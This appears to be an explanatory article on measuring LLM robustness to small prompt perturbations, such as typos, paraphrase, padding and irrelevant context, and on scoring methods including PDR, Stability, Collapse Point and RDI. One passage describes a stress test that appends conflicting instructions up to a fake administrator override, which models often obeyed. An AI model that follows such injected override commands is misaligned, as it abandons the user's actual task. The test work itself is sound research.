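# Measuring how robust LLM prompting methods are to small input changes

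## What does it mean for a prompting method to be robust?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. People direct it with a prompt, usually an instruction followed by a question. Two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different answers. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. They gave Llama2-chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, a passage explaining that the derivative of a differentiable function can be discontinuous. They then asked it, in six different wordings, whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous.

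The model answered yes to the original question, typed in lower case, but the correct answer is no. It still answered yes when the first letter was capitalized, but removing the question mark from that version was enough to change the answer to no. It also answered no when the whole question was in capitals. It answered two paraphrases incorrectly, including one that asked whether the derivative is "guaranteed to be continuous". Two correct answers out of six is worse than guessing would do on average, so these results don't show that capitals help a model with calculus.

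Robustness is the degree to which a model's performance or answers stay the same under small changes to the input, and sensitivity is its opposite. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, such as a typo, a rewording or a new layout. Each version of a question, including the original, is a variant. A perturbation must preserve the question's meaning, or the test measures something other than robustness. As a practical criterion, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Meta, requires that the correct answer stay the same and that nothing needed to find it be removed.

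Rewording can easily break this rule. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,469 factual questions with nine machine-written rewordings each. One question asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and one of its rewordings asks for the "geographical location" instead. A reply about a confluence in Sudan was marked wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum, although the rewording no longer asks for a city. Romanou and colleagues checked their own perturbations with an LLM judge, and also had three human experts check the riskiest kinds. They found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

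Research on prompt sensitivity took shape in 2023. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2023) searched for damaging edits to instructions, including typos, synonyms and irrelevant sentences, and built 4,788 perturbed prompts over 13 datasets. Word substitutions hurt most, cutting scores by about a third on average. The paper also introduced the performance drop rate, which expresses the fall in score as a share of the original score. Its benchmark was originally called PromptBench, a name now used for the broader software library described in *PromptBench* (2023). *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi et al., 2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a single task varied by as much as 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, though the median spread over all tasks and models was 7.5 points. In one example,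 deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan et al., 2024) paraphrased whole instructions for 20 models and 39 tasks. The ranking of the models often depended on which paraphrase was used, so the paper recommended evaluating with many prompts instead of one. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these three studies, and later work such as *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) has examined how much of the effect came from the grading. However, Romanou and colleagues still measured sensitivity in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025.

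### The prompting methods

A prompting method is a way of asking a model to do a task. Direct prompting asks for the answer without any written reasoning first, for instance by telling the model to reply with only a number. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out reasoning steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and illustrates the difference with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when asked for the answer alone, but when prompted for steps it worked out that 3 apples were left after lunch, added 6 and got the correct answer, 9.

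Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt, and zero-shot prompting gives none. In Wei and colleagues' prompts, a solved problem about tennis balls came before the question about apples. The direct version gave only the final number of balls, while the chain-of-thought version also spelled out the arithmetic, which the model imitated. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model can reason this way without examples if the prompt adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. They tested direct and chain-of-thought prompts, each with and without examples, on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, using an OpenAI model of that year.

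| Accuracy on MultiArith | Direct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Few-shot (8 examples) | 33.8% | 93.0% |

All four figures come from clean questions. A method can lead on those and still lose more than its rivals to a typo.

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for one question and takes the most common answer. If five chains on the apple problem end in 9, 27, 9, 9 and 3, the method returns 9. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that sampling 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The vote works only where a program can check whether two answers agree, which is simple for numbers and multiple choice but hard for essays.

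Reasoning models blur these distinctions because they are trained to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Telling such a model to give only the number shortens its visible reply but may not stop the reasoning, so testing direct prompting requires turning the reasoning off or down. For example, Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and they regard the results as a lower bound on its performance under perturbation.

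### Template, question and chance

Mizrahi and colleagues define an instruction template as a string with placeholders into which the tester inserts each item. The request to answer with only a number is part of the template, while the question about apples is an item inserted into it. Zhu and colleagues write the whole input as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the item to solve, or as [P, E, x] when solved examples E come between them.

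It matters whether a perturbation changes the template P or the question x, because a change to P alters the input for every question in a dataset, while a change to x alters only one. The three early studies perturbed mainly the template. Ackerman and colleagues perturbed the question, imitating typing errors such as stray spaces, missing punctuation and slips to a neighbouring key. When developers write the template once and users write the questions, robustness to perturbed questions matters more, and a good result on reworded templates does not establish it.

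Answers also vary when the input stays the same. At each step, a model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely option. Testers often set it to 0, as Ackerman and colleagues did. This removes most of the randomness, but Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that parallel processing and the batching of requests still introduce small differences.

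Haase and colleagues also measured how large this variation is under the providers' default settings. They gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times on each model. Differences between runs of the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, while the choice of prompt accounted for 36%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 34% and 4%. Creative tasks invite variety, so these shares should not be assumed to hold for arithmetic. In both kinds of task, though, a tester who runs each prompt once cannot tell an effect of the wording from random variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so they treat the variation they attribute to prompts as an upper bound.

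### One table, two readings

Most measures of robustness start from a table with questions as rows and variants as columns. Each cell holds either the model's answer or a mark for right or wrong. Romanou and colleagues write the mark as Y<sub>ij</sub>, which is 1 if the model answers question i correctly under perturbation j and 0 otherwise. In the example below, the first row holds three of the real answers from Ackerman and colleagues, and those in the other rows are invented.

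| Question (correct answer) | Original | Case and punctuation changed | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative always continuous? (no) | yes, wrong | no, right | yes, wrong |
| Apples in the cafeteria (9) | 9, right | 9, right | 9, right |
| Tennis balls (11) | 11, right | 6, wrong | 11, right |
| Capital of Australia (Canberra) | Sydney, wrong | Sydney, wrong | Sydney, wrong |
| Keystrokes to type 1 to 500 (1392) | 1156, wrong | 1480, wrong | 1562, wrong |

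In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) describe robustness as the degree to which a model's output "remains stable or correct" under perturbation. They note that the field has no standard definition, and the "or" in theirs allows two readings of the table. A correctness-based score measures whether the answers stay correct, while an output-based score measures whether they stay the same, which a tester can check without knowing the correct answer.

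The last two rows show how much the readings can differ. The model gets both the Australia question and the keystroke question wrong under all three variants, so each row is three zeros if we record only whether the answers are right. The rows are opposites if we record the answers themselves, because the model answers Sydney every time but gives a different number of keystrokes each time. A measure that checks only whether the answers stay the same would rate the Sydney row as highly as the apple row. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge the general point when they write that an LLM "can be robust but have poor performance".

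Column totals can also hide the effects of perturbation. Accuracy is 40% in all three columns, so comparing only the totals would show no effect. Yet changing the case and punctuation flipped two answers, the derivative question from wrong to right and the tennis-ball question from right to wrong. Ackerman and colleagues also found changes in both directions in their real data, so the average change in accuracy understated how much individual results changed.

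To account for chance, a tester can run every variant several times and record all the answers in the cell, for example as "right in 7 of 10 runs". A difference between two columns is meaningful only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs within a cell.

### Why a result belongs to a combination

A filled-in table comes from one model, one prompting method, one task and one set of perturbations. There is good evidence that the result may not hold if any one of these changes.

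How much a small change to a prompt affects performance depends on the model, the kind of change and the task. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction, the performance of Flan-T5-large fell by 28% on average, while that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model of the same family, rose by 46%, so the new wording is neither harmful nor helpful in itself. Which model looks more robust can also depend on the kind of change. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level perturbation lowered GPT-5's performance by 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5%, but the worst padding of the prompt with extra characters lowered GPT-5's by only 0.8% and Claude's by 1.9%. The effect of the same kind of change also varies by task. When Zhu and colleagues appended empty phrases such as "and true is true" to instructions, scores fell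 by 2% on a reading-comprehension dataset and by 25% on one that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases.

Two prompting methods are therefore comparable only when the other three parts are held fixed: the same model, the same questions, and the same typos in the same places. If one study finds small losses for chain-of-thought prompting on mathematics and another finds large losses for direct prompting on trivia with a different model, the two results don't show which method is more robust. Using the same questions also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates this effect for two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at an accuracy of about 50%. Without matching the models' results question by question, a tester needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to rule out chance at the usual threshold. Matching reduces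 this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same calculation applies to two methods on one model.

Even when everything else is held fixed, a method's score can depend on the template used to present it to the model. Kojima and colleagues compared two methods on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With an answer prompt fitted to the expected format, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting scored 54.8% and direct prompting scored 12.7%. With the plain phrase "The answer is", the scores were 52.3% and 54.3%. Chain-of-thought prompting went from leading by 42 points to trailing by 2, with the same model and questions. A comparison that uses a single template for each method may therefore be comparing templates, and testers need to try several wordings of each method to find out.

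## How is the size of a perturbation set, and how is accuracy read across sizes?

A prompting method that stays accurate with one typo per question may fail with ten, so a robustness figure needs to include the size of the perturbations. This size, measured on a stated scale, is the perturbation's severity, and a plot of accuracy against severity is a degradation curve. Testing a single severity gives only one point on the curve, which is not enough to distinguish a method that declines slowly from one that holds steady and then fails.

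### Perturbation families and their scales

Five families cover most of the edits that testers use. The examples below alter the word problem about a cafeteria with 23 apples.

| Family | Invented edit | Ways to state its size |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise | "The cafetreia had 23 apples" | share of characters or words altered |
| Word changes | "The canteen had 23 apples" | number or share of words replaced, dropped, split or merged |
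| Paraphrase | "There were 23 apples in the cafeteria" | distance from the original wording |
| Formatting | five quotation marks before and after the question | number of characters added or layout changes made |
| Irrelevant context | "The cafeteria also sells soup" | number of added sentences, their length, or their similarity to the question |

Studies measure perturbation rates in different units, so the same percentage can mean different amounts of change. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines severity as the share of words altered, with one character changed in each. If words average five letters, a severity of 10% changes about one letter in fifty. A study that corrupts 10% of all characters changes roughly five times as many. Romanou and colleagues instead give every word a 50% chance of receiving a typo by default.

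Perturbation names are even less precise. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool with 68 perturbations in 11 families, built partly because two studies that both test "typos" may not make the same edits. The tool lists generic character errors separately from realistic mistyping, which imitates keyboard slips, common misspellings and doubled keys.

The same severity can also have very different effects. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) put neighbouring-key typos into about 10% of the words in French test questions, and their six models lost between 0.9 and 4.0 percentage points of accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues put the same kind of typo into 10% of words in English, and the four open models they tested lost between 11 and 15 points. The studies used different models and tasks, and Yu and colleagues left numbers and certain key words unchanged.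 A severity of 10% in one study is therefore not comparable to 10% in another, even when both count words.

Yu and colleagues aimed to put typos in 5% and 10% of words, and they report that they achieved 5.00% and 10.14%. They also nest the two levels, so the high-severity version of a question keeps every typo from the low-severity version and adds more. Without nesting, the typos at 10% fall on different words from those at 5%, and a question can become easier at 10% because an important word no longer has a typo.

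Irrelevant context can be measured on at least two scales, its amount and its resemblance to the question. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) varies the amount, keeping a deduction at four steps and adding rules that the deduction doesn't need. Several models still answered every question correctly with 128 such rules, while deepseek-r1:14b, a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) varies how closely the distracting text resembles the question. As the resemblance grew, accuracy fell and the models reasoned at greater length. One sentence that closely resembles the question could therefore do more harm than a page of unrelated text.

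Paraphrase has no natural unit of size. Romanou and colleagues sort their paraphrases by kind (new vocabulary, new grammar, or a free rewrite) but don't rank the kinds by size. Tran controls size roughly through round-trip translation, which translates a text into another language and back. A more distant language changes the original wording more.

### Checking that the meaning survives

A larger perturbation is more likely to remove or change something the answer depends on. Random word deletion clearly carries this risk. One sample in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) is "What is the of France?", which nobody can answer.

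Typos in numbers can also change the problem being tested. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues swapped neighbouring characters in randomly chosen words, which sometimes included numerals. Among mathematics problems that the models had solved in their clean form, 77% went wrong when the swap hit a numeral and 33% when it did not. But swapping the digits of 16 gives 61, which changes the correct answer. A model that correctly solves the problem as printed is then marked wrong, and the error is counted as sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues keep typos out of equations and other mathematical expressions.

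Testers use three kinds of check to catch such cases. The first is textual entailment, in which a model decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) uses an LLM to check that the perturbed text implies the original. This check alone would miss some bad perturbations. For example, adding "Two of the new apples are rotten and go in the bin" to the apple problem changes the number of apples left from 9 to 7, yet the longer text still implies everything in the original. Golsefid therefore adds an LLM judge to confirm that inserted sentences are irrelevant, and a check that the original quantities remain.

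An LLM judge compares both versions and decides whether the meaning, or the correct answer, has stayed the same. It is cheap enough to run on thousands of pairs, but it may make some of the same errors as the model that wrote the perturbation. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write their paraphrases and to judge them, so the judge's approval would be weak evidence by itself. Three people also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. To make sure the raters would give low scores when deserved, the team made about 5% of the items deliberately poor paraphrases.

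Human annotators are the most trustworthy check but also the slowest, so studies usually have them review only a sample. Romanou and colleagues had three experts label 35 examples per benchmark of each of their four riskiest word-level edits (typos, dropped function words, merged words and split words). The experts agreed with each other in 89% of cases, and an LLM judge, GPT-5, agreed with them in 94%. GPT-5 then read 2,400 examples and found five failures, a success rate of 99.8%. The failures involved wording that carries the logic of a question, such as "greater than". The 99.8% figure covers only those four edits, not the personas and emotional phrases that Brittlebench also adds to prompts.

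Yu and colleagues combined the two approaches differently. Two LLMs screened all 4,200 question sets, each containing an original question and its two perturbed versions. Three annotators then examined the 26 sets with a failed or invalid screening result and a random 210 of the rest. The team replaced four.

A count of changed characters can't replace any of these checks. Tran had an LLM judge compare the meaning of 313 pairs of texts, and also computed each pair's length-adjusted edit distance, which is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The two measures were only weakly correlated (rank correlation −0.37). The judge rated formatting and padding changes as preserving the meaning every time, and word-level changes as doing so 74% of the time. These rates are rough because all the pairs came from six input texts. Still, the weak correlation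 matters because several studies, including Golsefid's, grade severity by the number of characters changed.

### Golsefid's severity ladder

Golsefid aimed to place many kinds of perturbation on a single five-level scale, L1 to L5. The study starts from 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. An LLM wrote 5,673 perturbed candidates, and 4,473 of them passed the automatic checks. No person reviewed them, and Golsefid lists human validation as future work.

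The tests belong to seven families. Semantic Variation paraphrases the problem, Input Quality adds typos and other noise, and Structural/Format changes the layout while keeping every word. Context Interference inserts irrelevant but plausible sentences. Context Load pads the problem with on-topic material that the solution doesn't need. Conflict Instruction Stress leaves the problem unchanged and appends contradictory directions, from a mild suggestion at L1 to a fake administrator's override at L5. The correct answer stays the same in these six families. The seventh, Knowledge Boundary, makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or flag the problem.

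For the first five families, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

size = 1 − 2M / T

Here M is the number of matching characters in the original and perturbed texts, and T is the combined length of the two texts. If a 100-character problem gets one wrong letter, M is 99 and T is 200, so the size is 0.01. If it instead gets 100 characters of padding, M is 100 and T is 300, so the size is 0.33. Golsefid assigns levels by measured size, so if the LLM was asked for an L3 paraphrase but produced one that measures as L2, the test counts as L2. This is better than relying on the requested level, since an LLM told to paraphrase "more aggressively" may not comply. However, the cut-offs between levels differ by family, so an L3 paraphrase and L3 typos are not equally large.

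Conflict Instruction Stress has its own scale, based on how explicit the conflicting instruction is. The five Knowledge Boundary levels are different kinds of unanswerable question and are not ordered by size.

Golsefid tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and Microsoft's small open model phi4-mini. None of the four was a leading model by the time the study appeared. Each answered the original problems three times and every perturbed test once. The first row of the table gives accuracy on the original problems. The other rows give the study's "Stability" score, with the level at which the model "collapsed", if it did, in brackets.

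| Family | Tests | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 100 | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Semantic Variation | 573 | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Input Quality | 751 | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (L2) |
| Structural/Format | 818 | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Context Interference | 605 | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (L1) | 0.729 |
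| Context Load | 737 | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (L3) | 0.776 |
| Conflict Instruction Stress | 600 | 0.871 (L5) | 0.740 (L5) | 0.692 (L2) | 0.561 (L4) |
| Knowledge Boundary | 389 | 0.695 (L3) | 0.662 (L3) | 0.709 (L3) | 0.768 (L5) |

The models had different weaknesses. Noise badly hurt phi4-mini's accuracy but barely affected the other models, while extra text hurt gpt-4o-mini but not phi4-mini. Paraphrasing did not make accuracy collapse for any model, but conflicting instructions did for all four. However, a model that obeys an apparent system command has arguably followed its prompt, so conflicting instructions are a doubtful test of robustness to small changes.

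The models recognized the problem in 92% to 95% of questions that were unanswerable because information was missing. With an impossible premise, at L5, three of the four models recognized it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise went ahead with the arithmetic.

Those impossible premises distort the overall degradation curve, so it is safer to read degradation curves one family at a time. Averaged over all seven families, gemini-2.5-flash falls from 0.94 on the original problems to 0.46 at L5, and o4-mini falls from 0.98 to 0.65. Yet neither model collapsed at any level in the first five families, which include typos and padding. Golsefid attributes the drop to the impossible-premise questions, which are all at L5. Conflicting instructions also hurt these two models most at that level.

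o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash returned a final answer directly, while gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini wrote out their steps. This limits comparison between models, because differences between the columns reflect both the model and whether it wrote out its steps.

### What Stability and the Collapse Point measure

Golsefid's Stability score weights each test by the size of its perturbation:

Stability = Σ (correct<sub>i</sub> × size<sub>i</sub>) / Σ size<sub>i</sub>

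For the six families with a fixed answer, correct<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model answers test i correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model passes a test of size 0.1 and fails one of size 0.5. Its plain accuracy is 0.5, but its Stability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. If it instead fails the small one and passes the large one, its Stability is 0.83.

The formula doesn't use the model's answer to the original problem, so the score is a weighted accuracy and doesn't measure whether answers stayed stable. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every version of every problem would score 0. In the table, phi4-mini has a Stability of 0.776 on Context Load, which is higher than its accuracy of 0.723 on the original problems. The plainer reading is that the model answered 78% of the weighted tests correctly, not that more than all of its original performance survived.

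A second difficulty is that the weights use the number of changed characters as a measure of how hard the test is. In the 100-character problem above, the padded version counts 33 times as much as the version with one typo. Swapping two sentences of equal length gives a size of about 0.5, although it keeps every word. The weight of a conflicting instruction also depends on the number of characters, so a long, polite suggestion can count for more than a short command to ignore the problem.

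Zhu, Zhang and colleagues separated the two quantities in an experiment. They used mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence inserted, and added typos either to the text needed for the solution or to an equally long stretch of the irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the needed text. It fell by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant text, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Golsefid's formula would give both versions about the same weight.

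The type of error also matters. In another test by the same team, Llama-3.3-70B solved 95 of 100 clean mathematics problems. With 10% of words altered, it solved 79 when neighbouring letters were swapped, 91 when the errors imitated a bad scan, and 93 when they imitated misheard speech.

The Collapse Point is the lowest level k at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the original problems:

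CP = min {k : acc(L<sub>k</sub>) < 0.80 × acc(L<sub>0</sub>)}

Unlike Stability, this rule compares a model with itself, so it measures robustness in the ordinary sense. It also sets a lower threshold for weaker models: o4-mini collapses when it drops below 78%, but phi4-mini can fall to 58% without collapsing. For Knowledge Boundary, the rule compares how often a model recognizes an unanswerable question with a threshold derived from its arithmetic performance, so the bracketed levels in that row mean little.

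A threshold also exaggerates small differences, since a model at 79% of its baseline counts as collapsed and one at 81% does not. The six families with fixed answers have 30 combinations of family and level, averaging about 136 tests each. At 70% accuracy, chance alone can move the result for one combination by nearly 8 points in either direction, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because all the tests derive from the same 100 problems. A one-level difference between two Collapse Points is therefore weak evidence unless the underlying accuracy curve is also reported.

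### Reducing a curve to one number

Yadav and colleagues summarize the whole curve instead of looking for a breaking point. They compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked reply and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Their Robustness Degradation Index (RDI) at noise rate r is

RDI(r) = (A<sub>clean</sub> − A<sub>r</sub>) / A<sub>clean</sub>

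where A<sub>clean</sub> is accuracy on clean questions and A<sub>r</sub> is accuracy at that noise rate. This is the performance drop rate under another name, computed separately at each severity. A value of 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss, and the index goes below 0 if noise happens to raise accuracy. Golsefid's Collapse Point is simply the first level at which RDI exceeds 0.20.

To get a single figure, Yadav and colleagues multiply each RDI by the width of its step in noise rate, Δr, and add up the results:

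area ≈ Σ RDI(r) × Δr

A smaller area means less degradation. In an invented example, two prompting methods are tested with the same model and the same perturbed questions at noise rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Starting from zero, the steps between rates are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 wide.

| Noise rate | Accuracy of A | RDI of A | Accuracy of B | RDI of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.80 | – | 0.50 | – |
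| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.075 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

For A, the area is 0.025 × 0.05 + 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.065. The same sum for B gives 0.036. B therefore counts as clearly more robust, although A answers more questions correctly at every noise rate in the table. The Collapse Point also favours B, which never collapses, while A collapses at 0.30 despite still leading by 8 points.

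A weighted accuracy in the style of Golsefid's Stability reverses the ranking. With the noise rates as weights, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.43. Two published ways of scoring robustness would rank the methods differently on the same eight noisy results, because one measures how much performance was lost and the other measures how much is left. At every noise rate tested, A would be the better choice for users who make typos. B's flatter curve would matter only if the real noise went well beyond 0.30, where the lines might cross.

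The area also depends heavily on the highest noise rate tested. More than 60% of A's area comes from the last step. If the test had ended at a noise rate of 0.10, the areas would have been 0.005 and 0.004, and the two methods would have looked about equally robust.

The study found a similar case on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B had an average RDI of 0.319 over 32 noise conditions, against 0.408 for LLaMA-3-8B, an ordinary model of similar size. LLaDA was more robust in 88% of the conditions, but it answered only 18.5% of the clean questions and 12.8% of the noisy ones correctly, while LLaMA-3 answered 54.5% and 32.3%. Yadav and colleagues advise reading RDI together with accuracy under noise. On GSM8K, LLaDA had both a lower RDI and higher accuracy under noise (43.4% against 24.5%), so its lower RDI was a clear advantage there.

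Areas from different sources are comparable only if they use the same scale. With noise rates up to 0.30, the formula can't give more than 0.30, even for a model that loses all its accuracy at the first typo. Yadav and colleagues list areas as high as 0.766 for individual perturbations, so their scale must be different from the formula's. Dividing the area by the range of noise rates would remove the ambiguity because it gives an average RDI, which is 0.22 for method A and 0.12 for method B.

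### When more perturbation does not lower accuracy

All of these summaries are easiest to interpret when accuracy falls steadily as severity rises, but for some perturbations it doesn't. Romanou and colleagues added increasing numbers of typos, spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to each prompt and measured the accuracy of two large open models, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, over all the study's benchmarks. Typos caused a largely steady decline. Padding had an irregular effect. Accuracy stayed level or fluctuated mildly as spaces and line breaks accumulated, while quotation marks caused sharper drops at higher counts.

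The same padding can affect two models in opposite ways. In the study's main tests, adding five spaces to each end of the prompt raised the average accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.6% to 80.1% and lowered that of Qwen3-32B from 81.5% to 76.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so Claude's small rise may be due to chance.

The contrast may arise because models process text as tokens, which are whole words or common pieces of words. A typo can break a familiar word into rare fragments, and each further typo damages another word, whereas a sixth line break leaves every word intact. Results from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. Inserting the fillers "um" and "you know" barely affected accuracy at any severity, although it made the prompts longer. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean problems and 84.0% with fillers at 10% severity, but 56.9% with swapped letters.

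However, fragments alone don't fully explain the drop in accuracy. The imitation scanning errors broke up the text more than the swapped letters did, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy much less. When the share of affected words doubled from 10% to 20%, its score went from 91 to 93 out of 100, which is no real change.

Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as typos are added either. In the French tests, Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy with typos in 10% of words than in 5%, even though the 10% set included every typo in the 5% set. The probabilities it gave to the correct answers still got worse as typos were added. Accuracy may not reflect such a shift because it changes only when a different option becomes the model's first choice. Yu and colleagues found that most changes from right to wrong occurred where the model's top two options had been nearly tied on the original question. A few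 borderline questions can therefore determine whether accuracy rises or falls between two neighbouring severities.

Averaging over several draws of typos should smooth out many of these reversals. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used three draws and 1,000 questions per dataset. Their average accuracy over four models was 74% without typos, and it fell at every step as the share of words with typos rose from 5% to 30%, ending below 40%.

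## How do scores based on correct answers measure robustness?

At a given severity, a score based on correct answers reduces a table of right and wrong marks to a single number. Researchers use at least seven such scores, which can give completely different results for the same table. In the five-question example from the first section, each question had three variants, and the marks differed between variants on only two questions. The model got the derivative question right under one variant and the tennis-ball question right under two.

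| Score | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | points of accuracy lost | 0 |
| Performance drop rate | share of the original accuracy lost | 0 |
| Best-to-worst range | gap in accuracy between the best and worst variants | 0 |
| Worst-variant accuracy | share of questions answered correctly under every variant | 20% |
| Cohen's h (normalized, absolute average) | typical size of the change per question, in either direction | 0.20 |
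| Pairwise sensitivity | chance that two variants of a question get different marks | 0.27 |
| Brittleness score | share of the variation in marks that occurs within questions | 37% |

Accuracy drop, performance drop rate and range depend only on each column's accuracy, which is 40% in every column. The other scores compare the marks within each row, so they reflect the two questions whose marks changed.

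### Points lost and share lost

The accuracy drop is a subtraction:

drop = A<sub>original</sub> − A<sub>perturbed</sub>

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% is a drop of 5 points, or 5 more wrong answers per hundred questions. In *Too Big to Fool*, a study of misleading hints in prompts, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) point out that a fall from 60% to 55% is also 5 points, but the weaker model has lost a larger share of its original accuracy (8.33%, compared with 6.25% for the stronger model).

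The performance drop rate (PDR) measures this relative loss:

PDR = 1 − A<sub>perturbed</sub> / A<sub>original</sub>

Zhu and colleagues introduced this ratio in PromptRobust because their tasks had different scales. They scored classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by overlap with the expected answer, and translation by similarity to a reference text. A five-point loss may be large on one scale and small on another, but a ratio has no units. More recently, *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) used it to compare ways of protecting models from damaged instructions on three classification tasks.

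Even after dividing by the original accuracy, results are not always comparable, because a model that only guesses still scores about 25% on questions with four options. If a perturbation reduced a model to guessing, the PDR would be 0.69 for a model that started at 80% but only 0.38 for one that started at 40%. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, came close to this when Romanou and colleagues put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. Its average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is about what guessing would achieve, yet the PDR is only 0.50, as if half the performance had survived.

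PDR also treats gains and losses differently. Ackerman and colleagues illustrate this with a score that falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and another that rises from 0.1 to 0.8:

1 − 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.875

1 − 0.8 / 0.1 = −7

The two changes are equal and opposite, but their average PDR is about −3.1, which looks like an enormous improvement. This happens because losses can't push PDR above 1, while gains can push it down without limit. The asymmetry matters less when a tester searches for damaging edits, as Zhu and colleagues did, because few of those edits improve performance, whereas ordinary typos and rewordings often do.

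The problem appeared even in PromptRobust, which took damaging prompts found for one model and tried them on another. Vicuna-13B had an average PDR of −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67, on prompts with word substitutions chosen to harm Flan-T5-large. A few very low original scores, each producing a huge negative ratio, are a more likely explanation than the prompts more than doubling Vicuna's score.

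PDR is undefined when the original score is zero. This rarely happens with a whole dataset, but when testers calculate PDR for each question and then average, it happens for every question the model originally got wrong. Ackerman and colleagues set the PDR of such a question to 0 if the model also fails every perturbed variant, and leave it undefined if the model gets any of them right. An average over the defined values therefore leaves out every question that the model originally got wrong but answered correctly after a perturbation.

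In the five-question example, the derivative question is excluded from the average for this reason. The tennis-ball question has a PDR of 0.5 and the other three have 0, so the average is 0.125. The PDR calculated from total accuracy is 0. Both calculations are called PDR in the literature. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* calculates it from total accuracy, while *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) averages over questions. Readers have to check which calculation a study used before comparing its PDR with another study's.

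### Best and worst variants

Accuracy drop and PDR both treat the original wording as the standard, though it is often just the wording that a benchmark's creators happened to choose. The best-to-worst range avoids this by treating all variants alike. Sclar and colleagues call it the performance spread:

range = max<sub>j</sub> A<sub>j</sub> − min<sub>j</sub> A<sub>j</sub>

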